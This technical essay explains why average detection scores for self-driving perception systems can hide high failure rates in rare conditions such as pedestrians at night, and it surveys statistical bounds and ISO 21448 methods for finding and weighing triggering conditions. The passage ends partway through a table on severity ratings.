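1. An average score is a sum over conditions, weighted by the test mix.
2. Failure rates differ between conditions.
3. The mix of conditions in operation can differ from the test mix.
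4. Harm can concentrate in rare conditions.
5. A few examples cannot show that a failure rate is low.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish that a good average score does not show safety in a rare condition. The other three rule out the obvious workarounds, which are correcting the weights, dismissing the condition as too rare to matter, and measuring it on the few examples available.

### What the weights do

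If w is the share of the test pedestrians who appear in a condition and r is the miss rate there, then

average miss rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

A hypothetical network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night. Night accounts for only 2% of the pedestrians in its test set, but for a quarter of the car's driving and a quarter of the pedestrians it meets.

| | Miss rate | Share of test set | Contribution | Share in operation | Contribution |
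|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 98% | 0.98 points | 75% | 0.75 points |
| Night | 30% | 2% | 0.60 points | 25% | 7.50 points |
| **Average** | | | **1.6%** | | **8.3%** |

The same network misses about five times as large a share of pedestrians on the road as it did in the test.

An average miss rate limits how high the miss rate in any one condition can be, because no condition can have more misses than the whole test set. The limit is the average divided by the condition's share of the test set. If the average is 1.6% and night makes up 2% of the test set, the night miss rate could be as high as about 80%, so the limit is useless. If night made up 40%, the same average would guarantee a night miss rate of at most about 4%. A good average is therefore evidence about common conditions.

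The weights also influence what developers work on. A team trying to lower the test average would work on daytime detection, even though improving night detection would help more on the road. Halving the daytime miss rate would lower the test average to 1.1%, compared with 1.3% for halving the night rate. On the road, halving the daytime rate would leave the average at 7.9%, while halving the night rate would lower it to 4.5%.

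### How much conditions differ

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained YOLOv12, a recent camera detector, on BDD100K and counted how many of the annotated people it found in each combination of weather and time of day.

| Condition | People | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
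| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The difference between a clear day and a rainy night is much smaller than in the invented example, perhaps because BDD100K contains so much night driving to train on. Results are far worse in fog at dawn or dusk, but that condition includes only 22 people, too few to visibly affect the overall figure.

If the 22 people count as independent examples, the true recall in fog could lie anywhere between about 8% and 45%. Even 45% is well below the average, so a handful of examples can be enough to identify a condition where recall is poor, though showing that recall is good takes many more.

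Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on data that differs from it, which could be used to argue that conditions need no separate attention. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, which compared many models on tasks such as classifying photographs, satellite images and wildlife. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial image disturbances.

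Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern often results from averaging. They searched the unfamiliar test data for subsets in which better models do worse. In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.89 over all the test images, but −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images outside it looked more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight. Such a search will tend to find some subsets, but Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed theirs on models not used in the search. The subsets varied greatly in size, and the largest in a dataset of sketches was only 6% of the images.

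*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 30 camera-based models on artificially degraded nuScenes images, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and speed. Models with higher scores on the original images generally scored higher on the degraded ones. But one version of BEVerse, which scored 0.47 on the original images, kept only 12% of that score when the images were darkened. DETR3D, an older model, scored 0.42 on the original images and kept roughly two-thirds of that score on the darkened ones, judging by the benchmark's error ratios.

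A correlation between day and night scores only helps to rank networks. A developer who knows nothing else about two networks can sensibly choose the one with the better average. Even with a perfect correlation, the best network might still miss 30% of pedestrians at night.

### Correcting the weights

One way to correct a misleading test mix is to weight each condition by its share in operation. In the invented example, each night pedestrian would count 12.5 times (25% divided by 2%) and each daytime pedestrian about 0.77 times, which gives the correct 8.3%.

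Betschinske and colleagues discuss the same idea for test drives, called importance sampling in statistics. Testers drive more in difficult conditions, then weight their observations by how common those conditions are in normal use. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that had applied this to road testing, and they expect it to be difficult in practice because so many properties of a route could affect the system.

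Reweighting gives the right overall rate if the developer knows the operating mix, every important condition appears in the test set under the right label, and the recordings resemble the driving they represent. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Herd and colleagues warn that failures within a labelled condition may cluster in a subset without its own label, such as people in dark clothing at night. If most of the night recordings come from lit streets, counting each of them 12.5 times will not show how the system performs on unlit ones.

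Wrong labels distort results most where data are scarce. Suppose someone labels 22 people from clear days as people in fog, and the detector finds 14 of them. The apparent recall in fog then rises from 23% to 43%. The same mistake would hardly change the recall for clear days.

Correct weights also increase the uncertainty. If the invented test set contains 10,000 independent pedestrians, the plain average of 1.6% has a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points. After reweighting, the result depends mostly on 200 night pedestrians, and the margin grows to about 1.6 points. Herd and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined their results condition by condition. The estimated recall stayed at 65% because they took the weights from the same test set, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times higher. In their method, this is equivalent to about 1,150 observations instead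 of 24,650.

Even a reweighted average does not show how often the network misses pedestrians at night. The network misses 8.3% of pedestrians overall, but 30% at night.

A developer can show that a detector meets its limit without knowing how often each condition occurs in operation. Patel and Jung point out that an average over separate conditions can never be worse than the result in the worst one. A detector that meets its limit in every condition therefore meets it under every mix of those conditions, provided that each condition looks the same in operation as in the recordings. This approach requires enough data in every condition.

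### When a rare condition is a small risk

Some conditions are so rare that they add little to the average miss rate. In the invented example, night causes more misses than day only if more than about 3% of the pedestrians appear at night. If 1% did, night would add 0.3 percentage points to the average miss rate, while day would add 0.99.

A developer can sometimes reasonably dismiss a rare condition, but only if they know that it is rare in operation, not just in the dataset, and have reason to think that misses do no more harm there than elsewhere. Night driving in the United States meets neither requirement, since it accounts for about a fifth of the miles but three-quarters of the pedestrian deaths. This argument also covers only the total harm done by a fleet. A low total does not make the car safe for someone who meets the condition every day, such as a woman who walks home along an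 unlit road.

An average miss rate also gives every miss equal weight. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) separates hazardous misses from benign ones. Missing a nearby vehicle may cause a crash, while missing a distant one may have no effect. The paper proposes counting only the errors that could lead to a crash in a given manoeuvre, and counting them separately for each kind of weather, lighting and other visual condition.

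*EPSM* (2025) illustrates how far performance and safety scores can diverge. In its example, a car approaches an intersection, and its perception system fails to detect the one vehicle that is going to hit it. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most other things correctly. A score designed to reflect the danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04. This is a single scenario chosen to show the divergence, and according to the paper, performance and safety usually agree.

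Another option is to measure detection distance, which braking depends on. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes using the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, and reports that this measure shows differences between weather and light conditions that conventional scores miss. A late first detection might lower average precision only slightly, even when it leaves the car too little distance to stop.

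### When the planner or another sensor compensates

The rest of the system may make up for missed detections, depending on how the misses are distributed over time.

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, and half a second without a detection is dangerous. If a network misses a random 30% of the frames, the chance of a gap that long is less than one in a million. A network that completely misses three in ten pedestrians leaves a three-second gap for each of them. Both networks have a miss rate of 30%, but software that tracks objects from frame to frame can fill in only the first network's gaps.

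Experiments with modelled detection errors support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a self-driving car followed another vehicle while its perception failed in various patterns. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose, but the length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if these gaps were short.

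Whether perception errors persist across frames depends on the condition. Salay and colleagues treat errors from rain or snow in the air as independent from one frame to the next, while errors caused by how a vehicle's surface reflects light persist as long as the vehicle is in view. Errors in detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road are more like the second kind. The coat stays dark until the car is close, so the planner gets little usable information before then.

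A second sensor can help much more. The benchmark of degraded nuScenes images also tested BEVFusion, a model that can use a camera, a lidar or both. These are its detection scores:

| Sensors | Original images | Darkened images |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Lidar only | 0.69 | 0.69 (uses no images) |
| Camera and lidar | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The lidar makes up for almost all of the loss, although the two sensors together do slightly worse in the dark than the lidar would alone. So for a car with both sensors, the objection largely holds for darkness. It may not hold in other conditions such as fog and snow, which the benchmark left out of this comparison because they could degrade the lidar too.

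Betschinske and colleagues stress that redundancy only counts if the sensors do not share ways of failing. Multiplying their average miss rates can understate how often they fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss half of the pedestrians in fog and 1% otherwise, and 1% of pedestrians appear in fog. Each sensor has an average miss rate of about 1.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.02% chance that both miss the same pedestrian. The correct figure is 0.26%, about twelve times as high, because nearly all the double misses happen in fog. The gap arises even though the example assumes that the two sensors fail independently within each condition.

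### How many examples a low failure rate takes

The remaining way out is to test the rare condition directly. Suppose a network's true miss rate at night is α. The probability that it detects one pedestrian is 1 − α, and the probability that it detects n independent pedestrians without a single miss is (1 − α)ⁿ. A network with a higher miss rate is even less likely to manage this. If testers want at most a probability δ of passing a network whose miss rate is α or worse, they need

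(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − α) is negative, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this is roughly 3/α.

| Miss rate to rule out | Independent examples needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are minimums, because a single miss raises the number of examples needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473. Twelve examples without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 22%.

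The ISO standard's example for test drives uses the same reasoning with distance in place of examples. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, if A is the highest acceptable number of hazardous events per kilometre, the car must drive

distance = −ln δ / A

without any such event. For one event per million kilometres and δ = 5%, that is about three million kilometres. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the test routes must represent real use. If 2% of the distance is at night, the test includes 60,000 kilometres of night driving. Taken alone, those kilometres show only that there is less than one event per 20,000 kilometres at night, a rate fifty times higher than the acceptable one.

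With Bayesian statistics, earlier knowledge can make up for missing data, because the analysis starts from a prior estimate and updates it with each observation. In Herd and colleagues' data, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. Their method estimates a recall of 33% instead of 0%, with very high uncertainty. This is sensible, but the 33% comes almost entirely from the prior estimate. Knowledge from a previous vehicle would be a better starting point, although Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no standard way to turn it into a prior, and that small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably.

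Hüger recommends that testers keep reporting their results but also state how well the data cover each slice. In that study, a random sample of 200 frames included none that the labelling rule had marked as night. Without a coverage statement, a reader could not tell from the average score over those frames that the night slice was empty.

### Why successive frames are not independent

The bound requires 299 independent examples, which are harder to collect than 299 camera frames because successive frames mostly show the same people in the same light.

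Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between frames of the same recording. If there are n frames in total and m in each recording, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. Take the 602 night frames in the nuScenes validation set, about 40 from each of 15 scenes. The last column shows the lowest failure rate that they could rule out, at δ = 5%, if the network made no mistakes at all.

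| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent frames | Lowest rate they can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 123 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

Even a weak correlation greatly weakens the evidence. Since the true correlation is rarely known, the cautious choice is to count each recording once. This may still overstate the evidence, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive and share the same vehicle, day and weather.

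### A detector tested across conditions

Patel and Jung apply these requirements to a lidar-based car detector made up of four separately trained networks. A detection is uncertain if the networks give different estimates of the car's position and size, or assign low confidence to its presence. Detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold are not passed on to the planner.

Patel and Jung used data from one condition to choose a threshold for accepting detections, then tested it unchanged in another. The threshold was meant to limit the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. They moved thresholds between near and far objects and between clear weather and rain, in both directions. As a control, they also moved thresholds between detectors trained on two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. For each move, they used a statistical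 test to determine whether the new data showed that the limit still held, showed that it did not, or were inconclusive.

Besides the target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, Patel and Jung had set looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10% in advance. They had too few data even to choose a threshold at 0.1% and 0.01%. The other three limits produced 240 outcomes, but these were not 240 separate experiments, because they came from five random divisions of the same recordings.

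Counting every frame as independent gave conclusive results for 168 of the 240 outcomes, but counting whole recordings gave only 5, all showing that the loosest limit, 10%, still held. At a 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 recordings, and testing it takes at least 368 more because the test uses a stricter error probability. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, and each part of the divided data contained only 9 to 12 with rain.

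The frame counts are still useful as hints, and the rain result is the most instructive. Patel and Jung also calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC rose slightly from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. But with a threshold chosen in clear weather at the exploratory limit of 10%, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 0.09 to 0.17.

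Both can be true because the AUROC does not depend on the share of detections that are wrong. Before the threshold was applied, 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. Suppose the threshold accepts 20% of wrong detections and 70% of correct ones in either weather. Of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts about 7 wrong and 47 correct ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, it accepts about 8 wrong and 41 correct ones, so 17% are wrong. These acceptance rates are invented, but the results match the shares that Patel and Jung report when they pool all the frames. The frame-by-frame average rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

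In the more extreme move from nuScenes to KITTI, the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the transferred threshold no longer met the limit. It let through about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes, partly because uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI.

Meeting the limit could also be misleading, because some thresholds kept errors rare by discarding most of the cars that the detector had found. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed the frame-based test accepted at most 29% of the correct detections.

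The rain scenes differ from the clear ones in location and traffic as well as weather, so the study does not show that rain caused the increase in errors. Patel and Jung used one type of detector, and the nuScenes version had completed only about half of its planned training.

The zero-failure bound, the dependence between frames and the AUROC's blind spot also apply to cameras, because none of them is specific to one type of sensor. A confidence threshold chosen on daytime images needs a separate test at night, since darkness may shift the confidence values, just as changing the dataset shifted the uncertainty values. The measured error rates do not carry over to cameras, because raindrops affect a laser beam differently from a camera image.

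The choice of target matters even more for a camera in the dark than it did here. Patel and Jung limited wrong detections, but the main danger on an unlit road is a pedestrian the network does not report. A camera system that reported nothing at night would meet that limit. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real objects that the system must report to the planner. They would test it in the same conditions, with its own count of independent recordings.

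## How engineers identify triggering conditions

Engineers can test a condition separately only if somebody has thought of it or noticed it in the data. In clause 7 of ISO 21448, ISO (2022) therefore asks developers to search for potential functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that could activate them. The search covers planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. Developers then estimate whether the system would respond acceptably to each condition. They go on to test the system if they expect an acceptable response, and otherwise change it or restrict its use.

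### Filling in the table

Engineers can start from a known limit of the system, such as the contrast the network needs, and look for anything on the road that could reduce contrast below that level, or they can start from a condition such as rain at night and look for the parts of the system it could disturb. This invented table shows part of such a search for a camera system that fails to report a pedestrian at night.

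| Starting point | Potential triggering condition | Suspected insufficiency | Effect on the car | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Dark coat, no street lamps, low beams | The network needs more contrast | Does not brake | Dummy in dark clothes on an unlit track |
| Insufficiency | Pedestrian beside oncoming headlamps | Automatic exposure darkens the rest of the image | Brakes late | Same dummy beside a parked car with its lamps on |
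| Condition | Wet road at night | Few wet nights in the training data | Brakes late, or brakes for a reflection | First test again on a wet track |
| Condition | Reflective strips on black clothes | The network registers separate bright pieces | Does not brake | Same dummy with and without strips |
| Misuse | Driver uses the system in darkness outside its ODD | The system does not notice the darkness | Drives on with a poor view | Try to switch the system on in the dark |

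Each row remains a suspicion until a test shows that the car behaves hazardously.

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues filled in a similar sheet for a self-driving robot that uses four lidars to brake for obstacles. The sheet also has columns for severity, exposure and the intended reaction. One row describes heavy snow, defined as visibility below 500 metres with precipitation above 5 millimetres an hour. The snow shortens the lidars' range, so the robot may brake too late, and they suggest adding radar. Numerical limits like those for snow make a row testable. A row about darkness could give the light falling on the pedestrian in lux, instead of just "night".

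In their first pass, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added one condition at a time to a clear, dry road. This makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause but can miss the effects of combined conditions, such as clothing and street lighting in the IIHS tests.

ISO also refers to two methods that engineers have long used to analyse faults (Adee, 2023, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*). Cause tree analysis works backwards from a harmful event to its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of one part to its effects. Adee argues that both are poorly suited to analysing perception. A cause tree treats each basic cause as either present or absent and as independent of the others, but light varies continuously and depends on the weather. FMEA considers one failure at a time, but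 a sensor may miss something only when several conditions coincide.

### Guide words for a vision system

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. Experts go through a plant part by part and combine each property, such as pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine what could go wrong. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied it to computer vision in five steps:

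1. They modelled vision as a flow of information from the scene, through the camera, to the algorithm.
2. They divided this flow into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. They described the locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium.
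4. They chose 17 guide words, seven standard ones and ten about space and time.
5. They combined every parameter with every guide word and wrote down what each combination could mean and how it could harm the result.

For a pedestrian at night, the last step might produce entries like these:

| Guide word | Applied to | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Less | Brightness of a light source | The street lamp at the crossing is out |
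| Part of | Visible shape of an object | A parked car hides the pedestrian's legs |
| Other than | Surface of an object | Reflective strips replace the outline of a body |
| Where else | Direction of the light | A wet road reflects lamps from below |
| Temporal periodic | Brightness of a light source | A flickering lamp leaves some frames dark |
| Late | Exposure control | The camera adjusts only after headlamps appear |

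The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some have no sensible meaning and others have several, and the final list contained 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine computer vision experts a year.

The entries do predict difficulty, at least for stereo vision, which calculates distance from two camera images. Zendel and colleagues found that six stereo algorithms did worse than their average where the listed hazards occurred. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) extended the comparison to nine algorithms and five datasets, with a similar result, and listed test cases the datasets still lacked.

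The list is generic, so an engineer still has to find out which entries matter for a particular car and how often they occur. The guide words are also little help in finding what a particular network failed to learn. Some entries describe interactions, but the 947 entries form about 448,000 pairs, which is too many to test.

Later work has partly automated the use of the checklist. Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), describes classifiers that recognise visual hazards and preselect frames from raw recordings. By then the checklist had more than 1,000 entries, according to the abstract.

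### Starting from an unsafe command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the commands that control the car, not with the camera. Leveson and Thomas published its handbook in 2018. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death. They then draw the system's controllers, with the commands they send and the feedback they receive, and ask how each command could be unsafe. For the brake command, there are four possibilities:

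| How the command is unsafe | Example at night |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner sends no brake command although a woman is in the car's path |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes hard for the reflection of a lamp |
| Too early or too late | The car starts braking when she is only 15 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes when the network loses her for a few frames |

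In the last step, engineers look for reasons. Adee gives an example in which a motorway system does not brake before an imminent collision. The insufficiency is that the system wrongly computes that no collision is imminent, because its information about the obstacle's position and speed is inadequate. The possible triggers include a blocked sensor and a data connection too busy to deliver the information in time. A search through weather and lighting would not have found the busy connection. (Adee's example also includes a wrongly mounted sensor, which fits the definition of a fault better.)

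Engineers can therefore use STPA to find weaknesses outside the camera and its network. Before the Tempe crash, for instance, engineers who asked when a brake command would come too late could have noticed Uber's programmed one-second delay.

The method is less helpful for finding the conditions themselves, because experts still have to think of them. Adee adds that it cannot represent conditions that cause a miss only some of the time. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that it can also produce a very large number of scenarios, few of them edge cases (rare situations at the limits of the ODD). They describe newer work that searches these scenarios statistically for the dangerous ones, but this requires building a model for each application.

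STPA is still used. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes its application to lane keeping and to driving systems that contain neural networks.

### Eighty-seven conditions for a road sweeper

Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing triggering conditions but gives no specific procedure. They propose generating the conditions from an ontology, a structured list of concepts with their properties and relationships.

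One method uses an ontology of things in the surroundings, such as pedestrians, leaves and rain, and another of the stages of perception, from receiving light to classifying an object. Relationships such as "occluded by" and "similar with" connect things in the surroundings, so the method can describe combinations of them. An engineer considers each property of a thing at its plausible extreme and rates the effect on each stage. For example, an obstacle made of extremely unreflective material greatly weakens the laser signal that returns to a lidar. The engineer treats the extremes with the strongest effects as potential triggering conditions and ranks them by probability and by how serious the perception failure would be.

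Xing and colleagues tried this on a Level 3 road sweeper that used one front camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, and two lidars to detect obstacles and kerbs. They derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources, including pedestrians, rain and illumination, and tested 20 typical ones on a campus road.

| Outcome | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
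| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | Strong, low sun behind a pedestrian at nightfall |
| Hesitant braking | 5 | An umbrella hides a pedestrian's head |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 | A billboard shows a picture of a person |
| No reported effect | 5 | A street lamp is behind a pedestrian at night |

In five of the six cases with a wrong classification, the pedestrian's appearance or the light kept the camera from recognising the person. In the sixth, leaves covered part of the lens. The lidars still detected an obstacle but treated it as stationary, so the sweeper steered around the pedestrian instead of stopping and waiting, which could have led to a collision if the pedestrian had moved.

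The tests show that the method can find real problems, but not what share of its conditions are dangerous. Eight of the 20 conditions tested caused risky behaviour, but the researchers had chosen these 20 as typical, so the other 67 may be quite different. Two results also suggest that chance or small details mattered. The sweeper behaved riskily when traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, but only hesitated when the pedestrian also wore clothes of a similar colour to the barrels, which should have made the test harder.

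The method can miss anything the engineers leave out of the ontology or the selected sources. Fog and dust were not among the seven sources. None of the 20 tests covered darkness itself, because the sweeper's ODD includes night only when there is enough light.

Crossing one list with another is still popular. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) combines operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, to derive families of test scenarios.

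### Finding what the experts left out

Adee and colleagues use recordings to check whether an expert's list is complete. Their 2021 method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect under every combination of its direct causes. They tested it on vehicles that a lidar system missed, mostly on European motorways.

1. Experts drew the causes they expected, including weather, reflections, objects hiding one another (occlusion) and objects only partly in view (truncation).
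2. A program estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data.
3. For each object in the other 20%, the program calculated a p-value, the share of training examples whose outcomes were at least as improbable under the network.
4. It flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects had p-values below 5%.
5. Experts examined the flagged scenes for a cause missing from the diagram, added it and repeated the test.

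Suppose the diagram predicts that the lidar system misses 2% of fully visible cars in dry weather. If the system misses half of such cars in one scene, the listed causes do not explain the result well, and an expert should examine the scene.

On average, the program flagged only 3.7% of the test scenes, so the experts could inspect them by hand. In one round, they found a possible new cause in 33 of 62 scenes. They accepted traffic density as a triggering condition after adding it to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%. Adding the vehicles' activity, such as parked or moving, increased the number by 29%, and the experts rejected it. They could not decide on the difference between motorways and urban roads, because fewer than 1% of the data points came from urban roads.

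A drop in flagged scenes shows that the new diagram fits the data better, but not that traffic causes the misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown third factor could cause both. They could also test only the causes they had labels for. For example, five flagged scenes contained cars on a trailer, but no label recorded this.

The method also flags only scenes with unexpected results. If all of a developer's night scenes were recorded on unlit roads, the program would treat a high miss rate as normal at night. It would then flag few of these scenes, and the results would not prompt anyone to add street lighting to the diagram.

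### The effect of switching one condition on

A simple comparison of day and night recordings can be badly misleading. Suppose a fleet records mostly on country roads by day and mostly in the city at night, and pedestrians on country roads tend to be farther away and harder to detect. The table gives invented numbers of missed pedestrians for this example.

| | City | Country road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
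| Day | 4 of 200 (2%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Night | 54 of 900 (6%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

Darkness triples the miss rate on both kinds of road, but the overall miss rate is the same by day and by night because the night recordings come mostly from the easier roads. Adee gives a related example in which weather changes the light and also affects detection directly.

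The remedy is to apply the same mix of roads to day and night:

P(miss | do(night)) = Σ P(miss | night, road) · P(road)

The sum runs over the kinds of road. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(night) means setting the light to night, as in an experiment, without changing how anything else is determined. In the whole dataset, 55% of the pedestrians are in the city and 45% on country roads. With this mix, the miss rate is 5.6% by day and 16.8% at night.

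To estimate how darkness affects how often the network misses people, an engineer needs a causal diagram to decide which variables to correct for. Road type is one of them, because it influences both when the fleet records and how often the network misses people. Correcting for image noise would hide part of the effect, because darkness causes misses partly through noise.

Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, working largely at the German Aerospace Center, developed this approach for driving in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022). They stress that the missing arrows in a diagram are the informative part, because an arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, while a missing arrow means the engineer assumes there is none. If the engineer wrongly leaves out an arrow, the calculated effect may be wrong no matter how much data there is.

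Neurohr demonstrated the approach in the driving simulator CARLA. A car with a front camera and the detector YOLOv4 drove straight on at a junction while a cyclist turned left without giving way. The simulation ran 900 times with random speeds, starting positions, weather and numbers of parked cars. For each run, Neurohr used the deceleration the car needed to avoid a collision, a, as a measure of danger. The average causal effect of a condition is

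effect = E(a | do(condition present)) − E(a | do(condition absent))

where E is the average.

| Condition | Added deceleration | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high local light | 0.85 m/s² | +28% |
| Parked cars blocking the view | 2.01 m/s² | +82% |
| Heavy instead of light rain | −0.03 m/s² | −1% |

Rain appears harmless only because the simulator did not model its effect. Someone who saw only the result might have ruled out rain as a triggering condition. The figure for low light likewise depends on how realistic the simulator's dark images are. It also measures how hard the car had to brake, not how many more cyclists it would hit.

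Industrial teams also have to keep such diagrams up to date as the car changes. *CausalOps* (2023) proposes a process for this, in which system and safety engineers help build the models and others use them to look for potential triggering conditions.

### Searching through recordings

A developer with many recordings can also use software to look for conditions nobody has named. In automatic slice discovery, a program converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images, and uses the lists to group the images. It then picks out the groups in which the network misses unusually many pedestrians. A person or a language model looks for what the images in each of these groups have in common, such as wet roads and oncoming headlamps.

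Some groups will look bad by chance. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians everywhere, and the program examines 1,000 groups of 20 pedestrians each, about 11 groups will have a miss rate of 30% or more. Developers therefore need to confirm a group's high miss rate on new recordings. The search also depends on good annotations, because developers need them to tell which pedestrians the network missed.

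Fleet monitoring extends the search to cars already on the road. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of a safety measure. A car could save a recording when the driver brakes hard but the system does not, when radar and camera disagree, or when a pedestrian first appears in the object list only 12 metres ahead. These rules can find rare combinations that no test team would have set up. But if neither the driver nor any sensor detects a pedestrian at the dark roadside, and no incident follows, these rules would not trigger a recording.

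### Scenarios from language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose scenarios. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop and works in a loop:

1. One language model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and proposes a scenario.
2. A second model criticises the scenario, so that the system can refine it.
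3. A simulator runs the refined scenario and measures how well the vehicle or robot copes.
4. The first model proposes either a similar scenario, if the result looks like an edge case, or something new.
5. At the end, the researchers group the results and analyse the written descriptions to find the conditions that triggered the failures.

Hodge and colleagues report that this method finds more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the baseline methods. However, their scenarios concern the layout of obstacles, waypoints and goals, not camera images at night.

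One recent approach builds scenarios from crash reports and diagrams of the road network. Another, SERA, searches performance logs for failure patterns and retrieves matching scenarios from a database. A third uses one model to turn a written ODD into scenarios for CARLA and a second to correct errors, though people may still have to make small adjustments.

Language models can combine conditions far faster than a panel of experts, but a person still has to check the results. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) notes that different models may interpret the same traffic scene differently, especially when the view is partial or ambiguous. One model might therefore label a scenario unrealistic when another would accept it.

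The simulator is a more serious limit when testing night driving. A language model can easily generate a scenario with a woman in a black coat on a wet road between two oncoming cars, but the test is of little use if the simulated images lack realistic noise and glare.

### What nobody imagined and what nobody recorded

Experts can identify a triggering condition without recordings, before anyone has met it on the road. But they can miss conditions they do not imagine, and they may share the same assumptions. Searching recordings can show that those assumptions are wrong, but it cannot find a condition that the recordings do not contain.

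The two therefore work best in alternation, with experts deciding what to record and the recordings showing what they overlooked. Adee complains that engineers generally draw up a fault tree once and seldom use test data to improve it, and that ISO 21448 does not provide a loop for feeding newly discovered conditions back into the safety analysis. Even with such a loop, nobody can show that the list of triggering conditions is complete. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own method, however often experts revise its diagram.

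The reflective strips that caused two of the three vehicles to fail in the IIHS tests would have been hard to identify through expert analysis or driving recordings. Experts would probably have expected the strips to help, and ordinary recordings may contain very few people wearing them on black clothes at night. Kidd and Spivey found the problem because they tested a safety measure that many people would have assumed to work.

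## How engineers weigh a condition by its risk

A search can turn up more triggering conditions than a team has time to test and fix. Xing and colleagues derived 87 for one road sweeper. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) listed 81 potential triggering conditions for a generic Level 3 motorway system, including 22 forms of misuse. Engineers therefore rank conditions by risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

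### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales.

| Rating | What it measures | Lowest class | Highest class |
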